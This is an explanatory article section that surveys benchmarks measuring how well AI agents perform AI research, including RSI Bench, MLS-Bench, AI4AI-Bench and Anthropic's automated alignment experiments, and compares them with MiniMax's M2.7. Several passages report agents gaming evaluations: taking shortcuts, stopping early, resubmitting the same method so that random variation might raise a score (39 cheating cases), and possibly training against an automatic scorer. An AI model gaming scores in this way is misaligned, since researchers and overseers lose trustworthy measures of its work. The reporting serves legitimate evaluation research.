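MiniMax's releases don't show how much its agents contributed to each model, but a benchmark can show how well an agent does research on its own. The data company Scale AI published one such benchmark, RSI Bench, on 2 December 2026. About 60 AI researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which cover ten areas of AI development, from choosing training data to making a finished model run faster. Yi and Gosai (2026) conclude in *Introducing RSI Bench* that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 13 models they tested, scored 29.7%.

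### How RSI Bench works

In each task, the agent gets a working baseline, along with code, data, models and a script for checking its progress. It can edit, train and measure as often as its compute budget allows. The budget is up to 12 H100-hours, which is 12 hours on one H100 chip or three hours on four. The agent then submits its method, a recipe for reproducing it and a written summary. Scale copies only these into a clean environment and scores them on a hidden test. Each model makes three attempts at every task, and Scale averages the results.

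The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, much like the measure that Ursekar and colleagues used for harness edits. In Yi and Gosai's example, the baseline solves 11% of a set of problems and the agent reaches 74%, so it gained 63 of the 89 possible points, or 71%. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100%, and an invalid submission gets zero.

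Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 27.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at around 25–26%. The agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the long first stage of learning from text. Yi and Gosai blame the failures as much on behaviour as on technical skill, because agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. An agent that stops after 4 of its 12 chip-hours gives up two-thirds of the experiments it could have run.

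Scores are rising quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 24.9%. The two models came out about two and a half months apart, not within about a month as Yi and Gosai write. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With only 45 tasks, some of the gain could be luck. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the gain would be about 3 points.

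The announcement names five of the 13 models, and none of the five is from MiniMax. MiniMax released M4 a day later.

### Why 29.7% isn't a share of AI research

GPT-6.2 Astra's score doesn't mean that it can do 29.7% of AI research, mainly because Scale sets 100% at the best score in theory, such as perfect accuracy or zero loss. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that this isn't always achievable. For instance, no model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because nobody can predict every next word.

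Suppose a baseline has a loss of 3.0, and the best human team, using the same compute, could lower it to 2.7 and score 10%. An agent that lowered the loss to 2.8 would make two-thirds of that improvement but score 6.7%. If the pre-training tasks have a similarly low ceiling, scores below 6.2% could be better than they look. A human score would show whether they are, but the announcement doesn't include one.

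Scale's reviewers also accept only tasks that are still hard for the best models. They would reject a task that agents already do perfectly, even if it used to take every researcher a day a week, so the average leaves out some of the work that agents have automated most fully. A low score is compatible with AI speeding up research a good deal, as METR found at Anthropic, because an agent can save a researcher hours of debugging without beating a baseline.

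In other ways, the benchmark is easier than real research. Somebody has already chosen the question, built the baseline and decided how to measure success. The best models still fall short on less clearly defined work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

### Inventing a better method

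*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an older benchmark, does include a human comparison. It has 140 tasks in 12 fields of machine learning. In each, the agent tries to improve one component, such as a loss function or an optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). The agent can edit only that component, and the benchmark rejects submissions that make the model much larger, since a bigger model often scores higher without a better method.

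Every task comes with at least three human methods, including the strongest one the researchers could reproduce, and the agent can read the code for these methods. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The researchers test the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets, and combine the results with a geometric mean, which gives a low score to a method that works in only some of them. For example, scores of 60, 60 and 5 have an ordinary average of 42 but a geometric mean of 26.

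| | After the first test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |

An agent that copied the best human method for every task would have scored about 42.6. All five agents scored lower, so their new ideas were usually worse than the human methods available to them. But in optimisation and theory, the top three agents all beat the human average of 41.3, and Opus 4.6 reached 50.1. Opus 4.6 also came out ahead in robotics.

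The agents had at most 20 actions and three tests per task, and no web search. The models date from early 2026, and later ones would probably do better. But Lyu and colleagues also gave agents much more computing power. This raised the best score for a while on simpler tasks, but it never brought an agent up to the human level on a harder deep-learning task. Two of the methods kept or improved their scores in the settings the agent could see while getting worse in a hidden one. The same could have happened in M2.7's 100 rounds.

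Lyu and colleagues also asked the agents to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The weaker models did better at tuning than at inventing, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well at both. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new.

Agents also had trouble deciding which experiments to run. On five pre-training tasks, the researchers replaced two of the three full-size tests with a computing budget that the agent could divide among small and large models. Human researchers work this way, testing an idea at small scale before starting a large run. Most agents did worse with the extra freedom. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its computing budget.

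### Changing how a model learns

A new training algorithm matters more for recursive self-improvement than most other changes, because every later training run can use it. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can design one. They took ten research projects, each with its own training method, and gave an agent four hours on one B300 chip to improve the code. They then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a test the agent couldn't access.

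On their scale, 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the project's original algorithm, and 1 is the best possible result. Six models, tested at several levels of reasoning effort, averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 0.250, about 17% of the way from the original algorithm to the best possible result. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent produced something worse than the original or nothing usable.

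The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the best results that any agent achieved on seven of them:

| Task | Original algorithm | Best agent | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to solve Sokoban puzzles | 17% solved | 100% solved | 100% |
| Making generated images more attractive | 5.84 | 17.7 | 68% |
| Removing most of a model's weights with little damage (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 36% |
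| Following instructions exactly | 42.4% | 62.2% | 34% |
| Modelling molecules (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 3% |
| Solving competition maths | 43.6% | 44.9% | 2% |
| Writing code | 12.7% | 13.8% | 1% |

In post-training, the agents made large gains on puzzles and instruction-following but hardly any on maths or coding. The maths model has only 1.5 billion weights, so a perfect score was probably out of reach with any algorithm. The image result also warrants some caution because the agents could train against the automatic scorer that rates the pictures.

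On the Sokoban task, the successful agents made a big gain without inventing much. The original project used reinforcement learning, so the model had to find solutions for itself. The agents instead generated puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. Imitation is an old idea, and the agents' contribution was to see that it suited this problem better. Without this task, Opus 5's average would fall from 0.25 to 0.20.

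Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 left the learning algorithm unchanged and adjusted only how it was run, for example by training for longer or changing the learning rate. The 122 that changed the algorithm scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models attempted such changes more often, so part of the difference is due to the models' ability. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of submissions that changed the algorithm from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

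Chi and colleagues did not have human experts attempt the tasks, so nobody knows how well a good researcher would do in four hours. Most people would also find it hard to beat a published algorithm in that time.

### Safety research with and without a score

Research on making AI systems safe gives a clearer contrast, because some of it has a quick, automatic score and some has none.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten common alignment failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents shared their results and spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. An attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents couldn't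 copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The agents' top methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

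The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, so some of the agents' lead is luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues also ran a second comparison that is harder to dismiss. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from directions the agents chose. The two groups ended up with similar scores, so a human idea gave the agents no advantage on these problems.

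The agents didn't need very original ideas either. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the small model on its own better answers, an approach close to published work.

Another experiment came closer to a model working on its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable, whereas OpenAI's demonstration with GPT-5.6 had a stronger model train a weaker one. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a broad safety audit, not far below the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. Sonnet 5 could only write data and didn't choose the training method.

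Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. M2.7's harness loop could also have rewarded resubmitting the same method.

Models do much worse when they have to judge research without running it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance.

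Each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so the test can't rank the models, and even Fable 5's 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The 77% human standard is also less reliable than it looks. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and Baig and colleagues kept the pairs in which people felt sure and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the people in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used very few tokens, so neither had given a considered opinion.

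A second test supports the same conclusion, though. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models whether research proposals were sound, and with ordinary instructions they approved about 65% of the unsound ones. Stricter instructions cut this to about 15%, but overall accuracy improved much less, which suggests the models also began rejecting many sound ones.

Agents can beat experienced researchers' ideas while doing little better than chance at picking between two proposals, mostly because they can test many ideas quickly. Anthropic's agents didn't need to know in advance which of 150 methods would work, because trying all of them took about 75 hours of chip time. If each trial had needed a week on a large cluster, 150 trials in a row would have taken almost three years, and the agents would have needed to choose well. Pre-training research is closer to that situation, since a method that helps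 a small model may not help a large one.

Some research can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. The success with ten measurable failures doesn't remove that worry, because someone had already worked out how to measure them.

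### Where M2.7's work falls

M2.7's reported tasks are mostly of the kinds that agents do well in these tests:

| Part of research | How agents do in these tests | M2.7's part, according to MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning settings | Dependable, but often for small gains | Adjusted sampling and training settings |
| Infrastructure and code | Among their best results | Wrote the research harness and fixed training code |
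| Post-training towards a clear score | Strong on some tasks, weak on others | Ran experiments that researchers had planned |
| Designing experiments on a budget | Poor in early 2026 | Helped; researchers led |
| Choosing which questions to study | Close to guessing | Discussed ideas; researchers decided |
| Inventing learning algorithms | Rarely attempted, and usually no better than existing ones | None reported |
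| Pre-training | Very small gains | None reported |

This makes MiniMax's account easier to believe. The company kept people in charge of planning and major decisions, where an agent of M2.7's generation would have needed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied with M2.7 in MiniMax's machine learning competitions, scored well below the human methods on MLS-Bench. M2.7 probably would have too, although neither Lyu and colleagues nor Chi and colleagues tested a MiniMax model.

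*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sorts benchmarks by what the agent improves. M2.7's two solo tests fall into different groups, since the machine learning competitions test improving a model and the 100 rounds test improving a harness. The paper puts AI4AI-Bench in another group, tests of improving the improver, because a better training algorithm can help produce the next agent. MiniMax doesn't report that M2.7 did any work of that kind.

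Even for tuning, an agent may not be the best tool. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which agents running Karpathy's autoresearch behaved much like programs that search for good settings, but did worse than two standard ones. Such a program might also have done better than M2.7 at finding sampling settings.

These benchmarks leave out a good part of M2.7's daily work, such as monitoring and repairing training runs. OpenAI's test of research debugging comes closer, but it is internal. A 12-chip-hour task is too small to include a large run that becomes unstable days into training.
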